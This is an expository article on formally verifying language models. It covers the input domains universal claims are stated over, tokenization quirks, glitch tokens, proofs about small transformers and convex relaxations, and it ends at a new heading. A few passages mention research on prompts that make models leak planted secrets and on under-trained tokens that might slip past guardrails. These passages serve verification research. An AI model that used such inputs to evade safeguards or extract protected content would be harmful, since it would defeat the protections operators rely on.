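# Token sequences and embedding space as domains for claims about every input to a language model

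## Language model inputs and claims about every input

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each fragment in a fixed list of text fragments is to come next. A chatbot writes an answer by running the model repeatedly, adding one fragment each time. People who build or regulate chatbots sometimes want a guarantee that a chatbot will behave a certain way without exception. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of laws that would require a chatbot to admit that it is a machine when a user asks. Users can ask this in a nearly unlimited number of ways, so no list of test questions covers them all. The alternative is to prove mathematically, from the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), that the model behaves as required on every input.

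A proof about every input to a language model has to define "every input", which could mean all the text users can supply or all the vectors (lists of real numbers) the network can process. Almost none of those vectors come from any text, so a statement can hold for all text and fail for some vectors.

### From text to next-token scores

A language model receives text as a token sequence, a list of numbers that each index one entry in a fixed vocabulary. The entries are called tokens, and a program called a tokenizer cuts text into them. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokenizer, uses the example "tiktoken is great!". The tokenizer turns these eighteen characters into six numbers, 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0, and a second function turns the list back into the sentence.

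Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote out the remaining steps as pseudocode for the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. The vocabulary is a finite set. Most of its entries are word fragments, though common words often have a token to themselves, and single characters are there too so that the vocabulary can spell any word. The model holds a matrix $W_e$ with one column per entry, and the column for a token is its token embedding. For the example sentence the model copies out the column for token 83, then the column for token 8251, and so on, and adds to each a second vector that encodes the position. For the token $x[t]$ at position $t$ the result is

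$$e_t = W_e[:, x[t]] + W_p[:, t]$$

The six vectors that replaced the six integers pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, which gives one score for every vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentiated scores.

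The process is discrete up to the lookup in $W_e$, with finitely many choices at each position. Everything afterwards is arithmetic on real numbers, which works just as well on vectors that aren't in the table, and nothing in the layers checks where a vector came from. For example, Phuong and Hutter describe Gato, a DeepMind model for images as well as text, in which a separate network converts image patches into vectors for the transformer without using a vocabulary. The process becomes discrete again only when the software picks one token from the probabilities.

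Embedding space contains every input the layers could receive, with any vector of the right length at each position. The token embeddings are scattered points in this space. Any other vector is an unreachable embedding, since no text produces it. Someone with access to the network's internals can still feed one in. Soft prompts, which are input vectors that an optimizer sets, generally consist of unreachable embeddings.

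### A domain plus a specification

A universal claim states that a property (its specification) holds for every input in a given set (its domain). *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the standard form of the task, which is to prove that a true-or-false condition on the output holds for every point in a region of input space. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the same task as a search for a point that meets the input condition and gives an unsafe output. If no such point exists, the claim is true.

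The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contains an example in which the function is f(x) = x, the domain is every number within 0.1 of 1, and the specification is that the output be at least 1. The claim that every input meets this specification is false, since 0.99 is in the domain and f(0.99) = 0.99. If the domain includes only the whole numbers within 0.1 of 1, its only member is 1, and the claim is true for the same function and specification. The same problem arises for language models in many more dimensions, where token embeddings correspond to the whole numbers.

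The claim that a model never outputs some token X has to be restated before anyone can prove it, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Software that samples from the full set of probabilities could therefore in principle produce X after any input. A workable specification is that X never has the highest probability, which rules out X if the software always picks the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding.

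The meaning of a claim that no input makes the model rank X first depends on which inputs it covers. Over text, the claim concerns what a user can cause by typing. Over all token sequences, it also covers a person who sends the model token numbers directly. Over embedding space, it covers anyone who can write arbitrary vectors into the model, and a single vector that makes the model rank X first makes the claim false, even if no text has that effect.

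### Four nested domains

Each domain in this table contains the one above it, once the lookup has turned tokens into vectors.

| Domain | Contents | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Every token sequence that the tokenizer produces from some text | |
| Token sequences | Every list of vocabulary entries up to a length limit | A sequence with the beginning-of-sequence marker in the middle |
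| Weighted averages | At each position, any weighted average of token embeddings | The point halfway between the vectors of two tokens |
| Embedding space | Any vector at each position | A vector a thousand times as long as any token's |

The first two sets are finite if sequence length is limited. Some transformers have a built-in limit because training produced position vectors only up to a maximum length. Others compute position vectors from a formula, which Phuong and Hutter note can in theory handle sequences of any length, so the limit has to be part of the claim. The weighted averages at each position form the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is infinite but bounded, while embedding space is unbounded.

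Many published results use a domain that does not fit into this chain, commonly a small ball around the vector for one sentence. The ball contains points that correspond to no text, and it leaves out nearly all other text. Casadio and colleagues, who study classifiers that receive one vector per sentence, report that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to valid sentences. Researchers developed verification methods mainly for image classifiers, where this problem hardly arises because every point in the space is a valid image.

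An activation is any intermediate value that a network computes. Researchers looking for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, routinely overwrite activations to see what changes, which is called patching. An overwritten activation is an intervention on the computation, not an input to it. Hadad and colleagues, who experiment on vision models, therefore give two separate guarantees. One covers every input in a continuous region. The other covers a fixed reference input, with the activations outside the circuit taking any value that inputs from a region could produce.

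### What a proof or a counterexample settles

Suppose that domain A lies inside domain B and that the same specification applies to both. A proof that every member of B meets the specification also covers every member of A, and a counterexample in A also refutes the claim over B. But a proof over A does not show that the rest of B meets the specification, and a counterexample in B refutes the claim over A only if it lies in A.

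The claim about token X has a real instance that shows both halves of this. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, asked whether some tokens can never come out on top, whatever the input. They looked only at the last step, where the score of token $i$ is the product $w_i \cdot h$ of a weight vector $w_i$ with the final activation $h$ (some models also add a constant). Suppose that the weight vector of X is a weighted average of the others, $w_X = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i$. Then for every $h$

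$$w_X \cdot h = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(w_i \cdot h) \le \max_i \,(w_i \cdot h)$$

and some other token always scores at least as high. No text can change that, because every text has to pass through some final activation $h$.

Grivas and colleagues extended the test to models with the added constant and ran it on 7 language models and 143 translation models. None of the language models had a token that could never rank first. Thirteen of the translation models did, though these tokens were mostly rare fragments and noise. The proofs assume that each entry of $h$ lies between −100 and 100, which the researchers checked for two of the models. Finding an $h$ that ranks X first is much weaker evidence that the model can produce X, because it does not show that any text leads the layers to that $h$. Grivas and colleagues expect some tokens to be very hard to produce for this reason. The output layer's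 design does not force a model to have tokens that can never rank first. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that, with activations of two or more dimensions, the layer can in principle rank the correct token first, but whether a given token can rank first depends on the particular weights.

The one-way logic also needs a specification that makes sense throughout the larger domain. "X never has the highest probability" makes sense there because the layers assign probabilities whatever vectors they receive. But "The model admits to being a machine whenever the user asks" has no clear meaning for an embedding that no token sequence produces, because nobody can say whether it represents such a question. The usual remedy is to require the same answer throughout a region around known examples, but that answer can be wrong even for inputs that are real text. Casadio and colleagues had a language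 model rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and one of the rephrasings was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the vector for that sentence falls inside the region, a classifier proven to meet the requirement will misclassify the sentence as a question about being human.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute universal claims. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it can answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the claim is true whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and its "violated" answers are always correct. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness, whereas *Adversarial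 Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) attributes protection against false alarms to completeness. In all three, a sound method may fail to certify a true claim but never certifies a false one, which is the property that matters for a safety certificate.

Grivas and colleagues combined an incomplete method with a complete one. They first run a fast search for an activation that ranks a given token first. If the search finds none within 2,500 steps, such an activation may still exist, so they use a slower exact method to determine whether it does. Exact methods also exist for whole networks made of piecewise-linear functions, but the problem is NP-complete, and in practice the running time can increase sharply as the network grows. Transformers don't meet the piecewise-linear condition because they use softmax. Most verifiers for larger networks therefore give up completeness and compute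 guaranteed ranges for the output.

Soundness and completeness are both relative to a domain, and enlarging the domain from text to embedding space preserves only soundness. If a sound verifier answers "holds" for all of embedding space, the claim is also true for text. A complete verifier run on embedding space returns a genuine counterexample whenever one exists there, but the counterexample may be a vector that no text produces, which is a false alarm for someone who cares only about text.

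Soundness is also relative to a description of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which verifiers normally analyse, from its deployments, which can behave differently. In one of its examples, the deployed network flips its classes.

### Why a reading of the weights needs a stated domain

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) divides research on how networks work internally into activation-based and weight-based work. Activation-based work runs the model on a large dataset and studies how it responds, so the dataset is the default domain for its claims, though a small one. Generalizing beyond that dataset is risky. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits which matched the full network on sampled inputs stopped matching it after tiny changes to those inputs. Weight-based work examines the weights directly and can do without data, so it has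 no default domain. The weights define a function on all of embedding space, and a claim such as "this part copies the token it attends to" may be true for every token but false for most vectors.

The problem also arises for single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a language model to write a short explanation of each nonzero weight in several small transformers. Each explanation states when the weight should be active, so it is a condition on inputs, and the researchers test it on data not used to write it. They also penalize explanations that are too broad, since one that covers every case would pass trivially.

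In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study 151 one-layer transformers that they trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with one token per number. They state their domain explicitly as all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Two of the weight matrices together determine what the attention step does with any vector of 32 numbers. Multiplying the product of these matrices by the token embeddings on one side and the output matrix on the other gives a 64-by-64 table that covers only the tokens. The table shows that the models copy the number they attend to, except for roughly the seven smallest numbers. The researchers estimate that this exception matters in only about 0.01% of sequences, assuming all sequences are equally likely.

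The domain is small enough to run the model on every sequence and count the correct answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses some knowledge of the mechanism needs about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Both figures are averages over the domain. A claim about every input also holds on any smaller domain within the original, but an average may not. A model that is right on 95.3% of sequences can be wrong on nearly 790,000 of them, and those could be the ones somebody cares about. Gross and colleagues can answer this objection because their proofs split the domain into groups and bound the performance on each, which gives a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences.

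## Token sequences as the domain

A claim about every token sequence needs a vocabulary and a length limit. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study whether any prompt can make a model reveal protected content, and they write the set of prompts as

$$\mathcal{P}_L = \{p \in \Sigma^* : |p| \le L\}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary, $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of its entries, and $|p|$ is the number of tokens in $p$. If the vocabulary has $V$ entries and sequences are limited to $L$ tokens, there are $1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^L$ possible sequences. With 200,000 entries and a limit of a million tokens, which are round figures for a large commercial model in 2026, this number has about 5.3 million digits. Even with a limit of ten tokens, there are about 10⁵³ sequences.

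Nearly every sequence in the set is as long as the limit allows, because each extra position multiplies the number of possible sequences by 200,000. Nearly every sequence is also gibberish. A single counterexample still refutes a universal claim, even if it is gibberish, but an average over the whole set mostly describes the model's behaviour on a million tokens of gibberish.

### Sequences that no text produces

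Most language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a body of text into bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same token sequence.

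Several token sequences can decode to the same string. If a vocabulary contains the entries c, a, t, ca, at and cat, four sequences decode to "cat": the whole word, ca followed by t, c followed by at, and the three separate letters. The tokenizer produces only one of them, called the canonical tokenization, and the others are non-canonical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents the options as a graph, with a node for each position in the string and an edge for each token that fits between two positions. Every path from the start to the end is one tokenization. A string of $n$ characters can be cut in $n-1$ places, so it has $2^{n-1}$ tokenizations if the vocabulary contains every possible piece.

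Some token sequences correspond to no text. Many characters take up several bytes, and a sequence can contain the first byte of such a character without the rest. One can test whether a sequence belongs to the text domain by decoding it and encoding the result. If this gives back the same sequence, some text produces it.

A model can respond differently to two tokenizations of the same text because it receives different vectors. *Broken Tokens?* compared performance on a range of tasks and found language models robust to the change in tokenization, though the 2026 study found that this robustness varies between languages. A model with similar scores under both tokenizations can still answer a particular prompt differently, so a proof about text in its canonical tokenization does not cover the non-canonical sequences.

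Token sequences that the tokenizer never produces matter even for a service that accepts only text, because the model can generate them itself. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports evidence that the canonical tokenization of a string is usually the most likely one and accounts for nearly all of the string's probability. Because the rest is not zero, sampling will occasionally split a word into unusual tokens, which then become part of the input for the next token. A claim about every step of a long answer must therefore cover more than the sequences the tokenizer produces.

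### Tokens that training barely touched

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the network, so some vocabulary entries are rare or absent in the network's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these entries "under-trained" and reserves "untrained" for cases with clear evidence that the entry never occurred. Researchers also call them glitch tokens, because an input that contains one can lead to invented or garbled output. *Fishing for Magikarp* also warns that an attacker might use such tokens to get around a model's guardrails, because they push the model outside its training conditions. Glitch tokens aren't especially rare. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 of them from ten models, including three commercial ones.

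An under-trained token, one whose embedding barely changed in training, is still in the vocabulary, so a claim about all token sequences covers it. A claim about all text covers it only if the tokenizer produces it from some text. Tests built from ordinary writing rarely contain such tokens, but a sound proof must account for every one in its domain.

*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair glitch tokens in a frozen model by local retokenization, which changes the tokens that reach the network but not the weights. Such a repair could make a claim about every text input true, but the same claim about every token sequence would still be false, because a sequence that contains the glitch token has the same effect on the network as before.

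### Filters and chat templates

Vocabularies also contain special tokens, which mark structure instead of spelling text. One of them might open the user's turn in a chat. A chat service normally inserts these markers itself and keeps users from sending them, so that a message which spells out the name of a marker arrives as ordinary characters. The service also places each message in a fixed template, with the operator's instructions in front and a marker for the model's turn behind. The sequences that a user can bring about in a single exchange then have the form

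$$\mathcal{D} = \{\,a\,u\,b : u \in U,\ |a| + |u| + |b| \le L\,\}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fixed parts of the template and $U$ contains the sequences that the tokenizer and the filter let through.

Feng and Stiller treat such a restriction as a wrapper around the model that returns one fixed harmless answer to any sequence outside $\mathcal{D}$ and otherwise runs the model. Certifying the wrapped system over all of $\mathcal{P}_L$ is equivalent to certifying the model alone over $\mathcal{D}$. A certificate for $\mathcal{D}$ thus depends on the filter as well as the weights. If the filter has a bug, or if the operator rewrites the instructions in $a$, the model receives sequences that the certificate doesn't cover. The same happens in the second round of a conversation, when $a$ also includes the user's first message and the model's first answer. Feng and Stiller avoid this by considering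 a single turn.

People who say "every string" usually mean any text a user can type into a particular service. The table compares those texts with the full set of token sequences.

| Input | Any text typed into one service | Any token sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Included | Included |
| An under-trained token that some text produces | Included | Included |
| A familiar word in non-canonical pieces | Excluded | Included |
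| Part of a multi-byte character | Excluded | Included |
| A turn marker inside the user's message | Excluded if the filter works | Included |
| The same message in another service's template | Excluded | Included |

The domain in the right-hand column is simpler to define and safer to certify, since it doesn't depend on a tokenizer, filter or template. It also contains more inputs that could make the claim false.

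### Running every case

Running the model on every input in a finite domain can prove a universal claim over that domain, if the domain is small. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and defined a domain of 4,096 prompts for each secret. They recorded the model's answer to every prompt, always taking the most probable token at each step. In 30 combinations of a secret and a model, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret.

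They calculated from the complete records that a random selection of 256 prompts, one sixteenth of the domain, would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of these 30 combinations. If only one prompt in the domain leaks, a test of that size misses it fifteen times out of sixteen. A test that finds no leak is therefore weak evidence for a universal claim, even if it covers a sizable share of the domain.

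A proof by brute force strictly covers only the version of the computation that was run, so the run also has to match the conditions of deployment. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, their conclusion about whether any prompt leaks changed for one of 48 fine-tuned combinations. Repeating the one-at-a-time runs in the same order reproduced every output. Rounding is a plausible cause, since computers round after each operation and the order of additions can change the result.

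### Replacing runs with tables

Larger domains need a proof that uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues show how such a proof works on transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers. They chose four positions because that was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly run all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 cases. Each model saw 384,000 random sequences in training, less than 2.5% of the total.

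These transformers have one layer with one attention head. They have none of the small networks that usually follow the attention step, and no normalization. Apart from the softmax that sets the attention weights, everything between the embedding lookup and the output scores is multiplication by fixed matrices. Gross and colleagues could therefore multiply the matrices together in advance and store the results as tables indexed by token or position. Let $t_i$ be the number at position $i$ and $q$ the last number. The model's score for the answer $y$ is then

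$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\big(C[t_i, y] + D[i, y]\big) + F[q, y]$$

with attention weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{A[q,\,t_i] + B[q,\,i]}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{A[q,\,t_j] + B[q,\,j]}}$$

Table $A$ shows how strongly the last number attends to each number, and $B$ adds a correction for position. Table $C$ shows how much attention to a number adds to the score of each answer, and $D$ does the same for positions. Table $F$ gives the last number's direct effect on the scores, which bypasses attention. Tables $A$, $C$ and $F$ have 64 by 64 entries each, while $B$ and $D$ have 256 each. Together, these 12,800 entries determine the model's output on all 16.8 million sequences. The formula is exact apart from rounding.

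The tables also show how the models work. The values in $A$ barely depend on the last number and rise steadily with the number that receives attention, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In $C$, attention to a number adds about 22 points more to that number's score than to the average alternative's. The remaining tables matter little. Setting $B$ to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

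Based on these averages, the number 30 in the sequence 10, 29, 30, 12 gets 77% of the attention, and 29 gets nearly all the rest. The lead of 30 over 29 is then about (0.77 − 0.23) × 22, or 12 points, far more than the typical entry of about 2.5 in $F$. In the sequence 29, 29, 30, 29, the three copies of 29 together get 47% of the attention and 30 gets 53%. The lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, which the last number's direct effect could reverse. Errors are therefore most likely in sequences with several numbers just below the maximum.

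### Why three distinct numbers are enough

Table lookups reduce the computation for each case, but there are still 16.8 million cases. Gross and colleagues reduced the number of cases using a property of softmax that they call convexity. They show that, with some allowance for the effect of position, "pure" sequences can stand for all the others. A pure sequence contains only the maximum, the last number and at most one other number.

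In the sequence 5, 63, 20, 11, the maximum is 63 and the last number is 11, which leaves the positions that hold 5 and 20. The pure sequences to compare it with are 5, 63, 5, 11 and 20, 63, 20, 11. If the model answers both correctly by a sufficient margin, it must also answer the mixed sequence correctly.

To see why, fix the maximum $m$, the last number $q$ and a wrong answer $y$. Let $v_t = C[t,y] - C[t,m]$ be the amount by which attention to the number $t$ favours the wrong answer, and let $a_t = A[q,t]$. Call a position free if it neither comes last nor holds the maximum. Ignoring $D$ and $F$ for the moment, the wrong answer's lead is

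$$s = \frac{c + \sum_i p_i\, e^{a_{t_i}} v_{t_i}}{d + \sum_i p_i\, e^{a_{t_i}}}$$

where the sums run over the free positions, $p_i = e^{B[q,i]}$ is the effect of position, and the constants $c$ and $d$ come from the positions that are not free. Now let $P$ be the sum of the $p_i$, and let $S(t)$ be the lead when every free position holds the same number $t$:

$$S(t) = \frac{c + P e^{a_t} v_t}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = d + P e^{a_t}$$

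Substituting these definitions shows that

$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, Z(t_i)\, S(t_i)}{\sum_i p_i\, Z(t_i)}$$

The wrong answer's lead in the mixed sequence is thus a weighted average of its leads in the pure sequences, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the wrong answer trails in every pure sequence, it also trails in the mixed one. Gross and colleagues reach the same conclusion by changing two positions at a time.

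The proof handles the two omitted tables, $F$ and $D$, separately. $F$ depends only on the last number, which stays the same throughout. $D$ contributes a weighted average over the four positions, which the proof replaces with the largest of the four values. That value may be impossible in practice, since it assumes one position gets all the attention. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers. Both assumptions can only make the model look worse, so the proof stays sound.

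Keeping the maximum in place is essential. A cruder argument would be that attention produces a weighted average, and an average is never worse than its worst member. Gross and colleagues point out that this argument guarantees an accuracy of only 0%, because it allows for a model that puts no attention on the maximum.

### From pure sequences to an accuracy bound

A pure sequence is determined, up to order, by its maximum, its last number, a third number and how many times that third number appears. There are 178,816 such combinations, about one for every 94 sequences in the domain. The computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

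The last step is to count the sequences that the checked cases cover. Suppose the maximum is 50 and appears once among the first three positions, and the last number is 10. The two free positions can hold any of the 50 numbers from 0 to 49. If 48 of these pass the check as the third number, the convexity argument covers every sequence whose free positions hold only those 48. The maximum can be in any of three positions, so 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 sequences are certified. The other 588 count as wrong, although the model may well get most of them right. Adding up the certified sequences over all such groups and dividing by 64⁴ gives a lower bound on the accuracy.

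The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, while the brute-force count gives 99.92%. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations per model, roughly four million times fewer than the brute-force count. It combines a theorem that applies to any weights of this architecture with a calculation on the weights of one model, so Gross and colleagues could prove the theorem once and repeat only the calculation for each model.

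Both figures weight every sequence equally, so an accuracy of 99.92% means about 13,400 wrong answers, and a single wrong answer makes "correct on every sequence" false. The cubic proof leaves nearly 790,000 sequences uncertified, and the average model gets about 770,000 of them right. A reader can't tell from the bound alone which of the uncertified sequences a model gets wrong.

The proof still contains universal claims about smaller domains. In the example above, it shows that the model is right on every sequence with a maximum of 50 in one of the first three positions, a last number of 10, and free positions that hold only the 48 approved numbers. Such a claim may be more useful for a safety certificate than the average, if somebody cares about the smaller domain and can enforce it.

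The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues trained further models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The cubic proof certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimated to be roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Shorter proofs and larger models

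Shortening the proof further can greatly weaken the guarantee. Gross and colleagues designed 100 proof strategies that avoid the cubic number of cases. One uses the steady rise in table $A$. If all the other numbers are well below the maximum, the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst about their effect on the answer, instead of checking each one. The best general version needs about 2²¹ operations and certifies an average accuracy of 70.2%, while some versions certify almost nothing.

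The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors. Table $A$ is nearly a simple pattern plus a little noise, and so are the matrices that produce it. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately, it has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't add up in a trained network. The problem would get worse with each additional layer.

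Their models also lack the MLP and normalization found in ordinary language models. An MLP is a small network after the attention step that transforms the combined vector in a nonlinear way, and normalization rescales the vector. With either of these, the contributions of the separate tokens would no longer simply add up, and the five tables would no longer determine the scores. Even for the models in the study, the theorem concerns exact real numbers, while the calculations use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues leave bounding the difference to later work. The task also has an exact specification, which few questions about natural language have.

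Later studies have removed some of these restrictions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies an MLP in a transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The number of operations needed to check the MLP on $n$ inputs is about $n$ times the number of its weights. The paper seeks a bound that needs closer to $n$ plus the number of weights, and it describes the MLP compactly by showing that the MLP approximately computes an integral. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the method to networks that learn other algebraic operations. It uses the proofs to compare different explanations of the same network, and its own explanation gives tighter bounds with less computation than earlier ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations by the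 guarantees they support.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand. The paper tries to avoid this with a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features. The features are shared across layers, which makes them more suitable for such proofs than single-layer features. All of these studies concern models trained on narrow tasks, and none comes close to certifying a general-purpose language model over its full set of token sequences.

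### How hard the problem is in general

A single attention head makes some universal claims surprisingly cheap to decide. Suppose that a model chooses between two outputs by the sign of

$$f = \beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and each $b_i > 0$ and $v_i$ depends only on position $i$ and the token there. Multiplying by the positive denominator leaves the sign unchanged and gives $\sum_i b_i (v_i + \beta)$. Each term now involves a single position, so the worst sequence has the worst token at each position. Finding it takes $V \times L$ evaluations instead of $V^L$. Feng and Stiller prove a more general result, in which earlier layers may first mix tokens within short windows and the domain may be any set of bounded-length sequences that a finite automaton can recognize. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence once with a fixed amount of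 memory, and it can represent many templates and filters.

The same algebra applies to the largest-of-four models, because a wrong answer's lead has exactly this form once that answer, the maximum and the last number are fixed. Choosing the worst permitted number at each position would show whether any sequence makes that answer win. This decides the universal claim without running all the sequences, but it doesn't count the errors, so an accuracy bound still needs the counting argument.

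The shortcut fails once the model has a second layer of this kind. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is then co-NP-complete, even with one head per layer. A prompt that violates the claim is easy to check, but no known method can rule out such prompts in every case without exponentially growing work. They also show that, for general models, short certificates can't always exist unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Sampling tokens at random can make certification harder, because bounding the probability of a leak may require adding up many possible random choices for each prompt. These theorems describe the hardest models of a given size, so a particular trained model may still have a short proof, and an incomplete verifier may find it.

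Without a length limit, there are infinitely many token sequences, so nobody can test them all. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which classify a sequence instead of continuing it. They proved that, for one class of encoders with unlimited numerical precision, no algorithm can always determine whether some sequence makes a given encoder produce a given output. The problem becomes decidable if sequences have a length limit or every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, but it remains intractable in the worst case. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can carry out any computation if they may write out unlimited intermediate steps, so general questions about what those steps produce are also undecidable. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*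 (2026) describes general positive results on decidability for transformers as still unexplored. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied fixed-precision transformers in which each attention step reads a single position. They found that the length of the shortest sequence with a given effect can be doubly exponential in the size of the network. A claim about sequences of any length can therefore be false solely because of an input too long for any deployed model to receive, which a length limit in the claim would exclude.

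## How continuous relaxations overapproximate the token set

A verifier can prove a claim about every token sequence in a domain without checking each sequence separately. In a relaxation, it replaces the finite set of embeddings at each position with a continuous region that contains them all, and proves the claim for every vector in the region. The proof then covers every permitted token sequence, but a claim that is true of the tokens may be false elsewhere in the region.

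### Hulls, boxes and balls

Let $S_i$ be the set of tokens permitted at position $i$, and let $\varphi(w)$ be the vector that the network receives for token $w$ at that position. A claim about all token sequences puts the whole vocabulary in every $S_i$. Published work mostly starts from one sentence and permits a few substitutes for each word. Verifiers commonly replace $S_i$ with one of three regions, the convex hull $H_i$, the box $B_i$ or the ball $D_i$:

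$$H_i = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{w \in S_i} \lambda_w \varphi(w) \;:\; \lambda_w \ge 0,\ \sum_{w \in S_i} \lambda_w = 1\Big\}$$

$$B_i = \Big\{x \;:\; \min_{w \in S_i} \varphi(w)_j \le x_j \le \max_{w \in S_i} \varphi(w)_j \ \text{for every coordinate } j\Big\}$$

$$D_i = \big\{x \;:\; \|x - c_i\| \le \varepsilon\big\}$$

The hull contains every weighted average of the permitted embeddings. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) builds its relaxation from a hull. The box gives each coordinate its own range, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses this relaxation. The ball contains every vector within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a centre. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) centres it on the embedding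 of the original word. Such a ball covers all of $S_i$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least the distance from the centre to the farthest substitute.

Because the positions vary independently, the product $H_1 \times \dots \times H_L$ is the convex hull of all permitted sequences. Any convex region that contains the sequences also contains this product, so no convex relaxation is tighter. Boxes and balls that contain the sequences are convex, so they contain the hull too, but neither has to contain the other. For tokens at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), a ball of radius 1 around the origin contains all three tokens but not the corner (1,1) of their box.

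The table compares the regions for a vocabulary of two tokens, with embeddings (1,0) and (0,1), and the function $g(x) = x_1 + x_2$. The function equals 1 on both tokens. The ball is centred at (1,0) and is just large enough to reach the other token.

| Region | Description | Largest value of a linear function $a \cdot x$ | Range of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | All the token embeddings | $\max_w a \cdot \varphi(w)$ | Exactly 1 |
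| Box | A lower end $\ell_j$ and an upper end $u_j$ for each coordinate | $\sum_j \max(a_j \ell_j,\, a_j u_j)$ | 0 to 2 |
| Ball | A centre and a radius | $a \cdot c + \varepsilon \|a\|$ | −1 to 3 |

The hull is a line segment on which the coordinates add up to 1. The box is a square, and $g$ equals 0 and 2 at its corners (0,0) and (1,1). The claim that $g$ is at most 1.5 is therefore true on the hull but false on the box, although both regions came from the same two tokens.

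Tighter relaxations take more computation. The formula for the hull needs one dot product per token, or 200,000 for a 200,000-token vocabulary, while the box and the ball need a single pass over the coordinates. A nonlinear layer also turns the hull into a shape with no short description, so Huang and colleagues switch to boxes after the first layer.

The product of hulls allows every word to change at once, so it is larger than necessary when an attacker may change only $\delta$ words. For $\delta = 1$, Huang and colleagues instead use the hull of the original sentence $x_0$ and the $M$ sentences $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that each differ from it by one substitution. For larger $\delta$, they stretch this hull away from $x_0$, so that its corners are $x_0$ and the points $x_0 + \delta(p_m - x_0)$. A sentence with $k \le \delta$ substitutions at different positions equals $x_0$ plus the sum of $k$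 differences $p_m - x_0$. The stretched hull contains this sentence because it is a weighted average of $k$ stretched corners, with weight $1/\delta$ each, and $x_0$, with the remaining weight. The region has only $M + 1$ corners, however large $\delta$ is. But it overapproximates, since each stretched corner lies $\delta$ times as far from $x_0$ as the real sentence $p_m$ does.

### Why verifiers avoid the list

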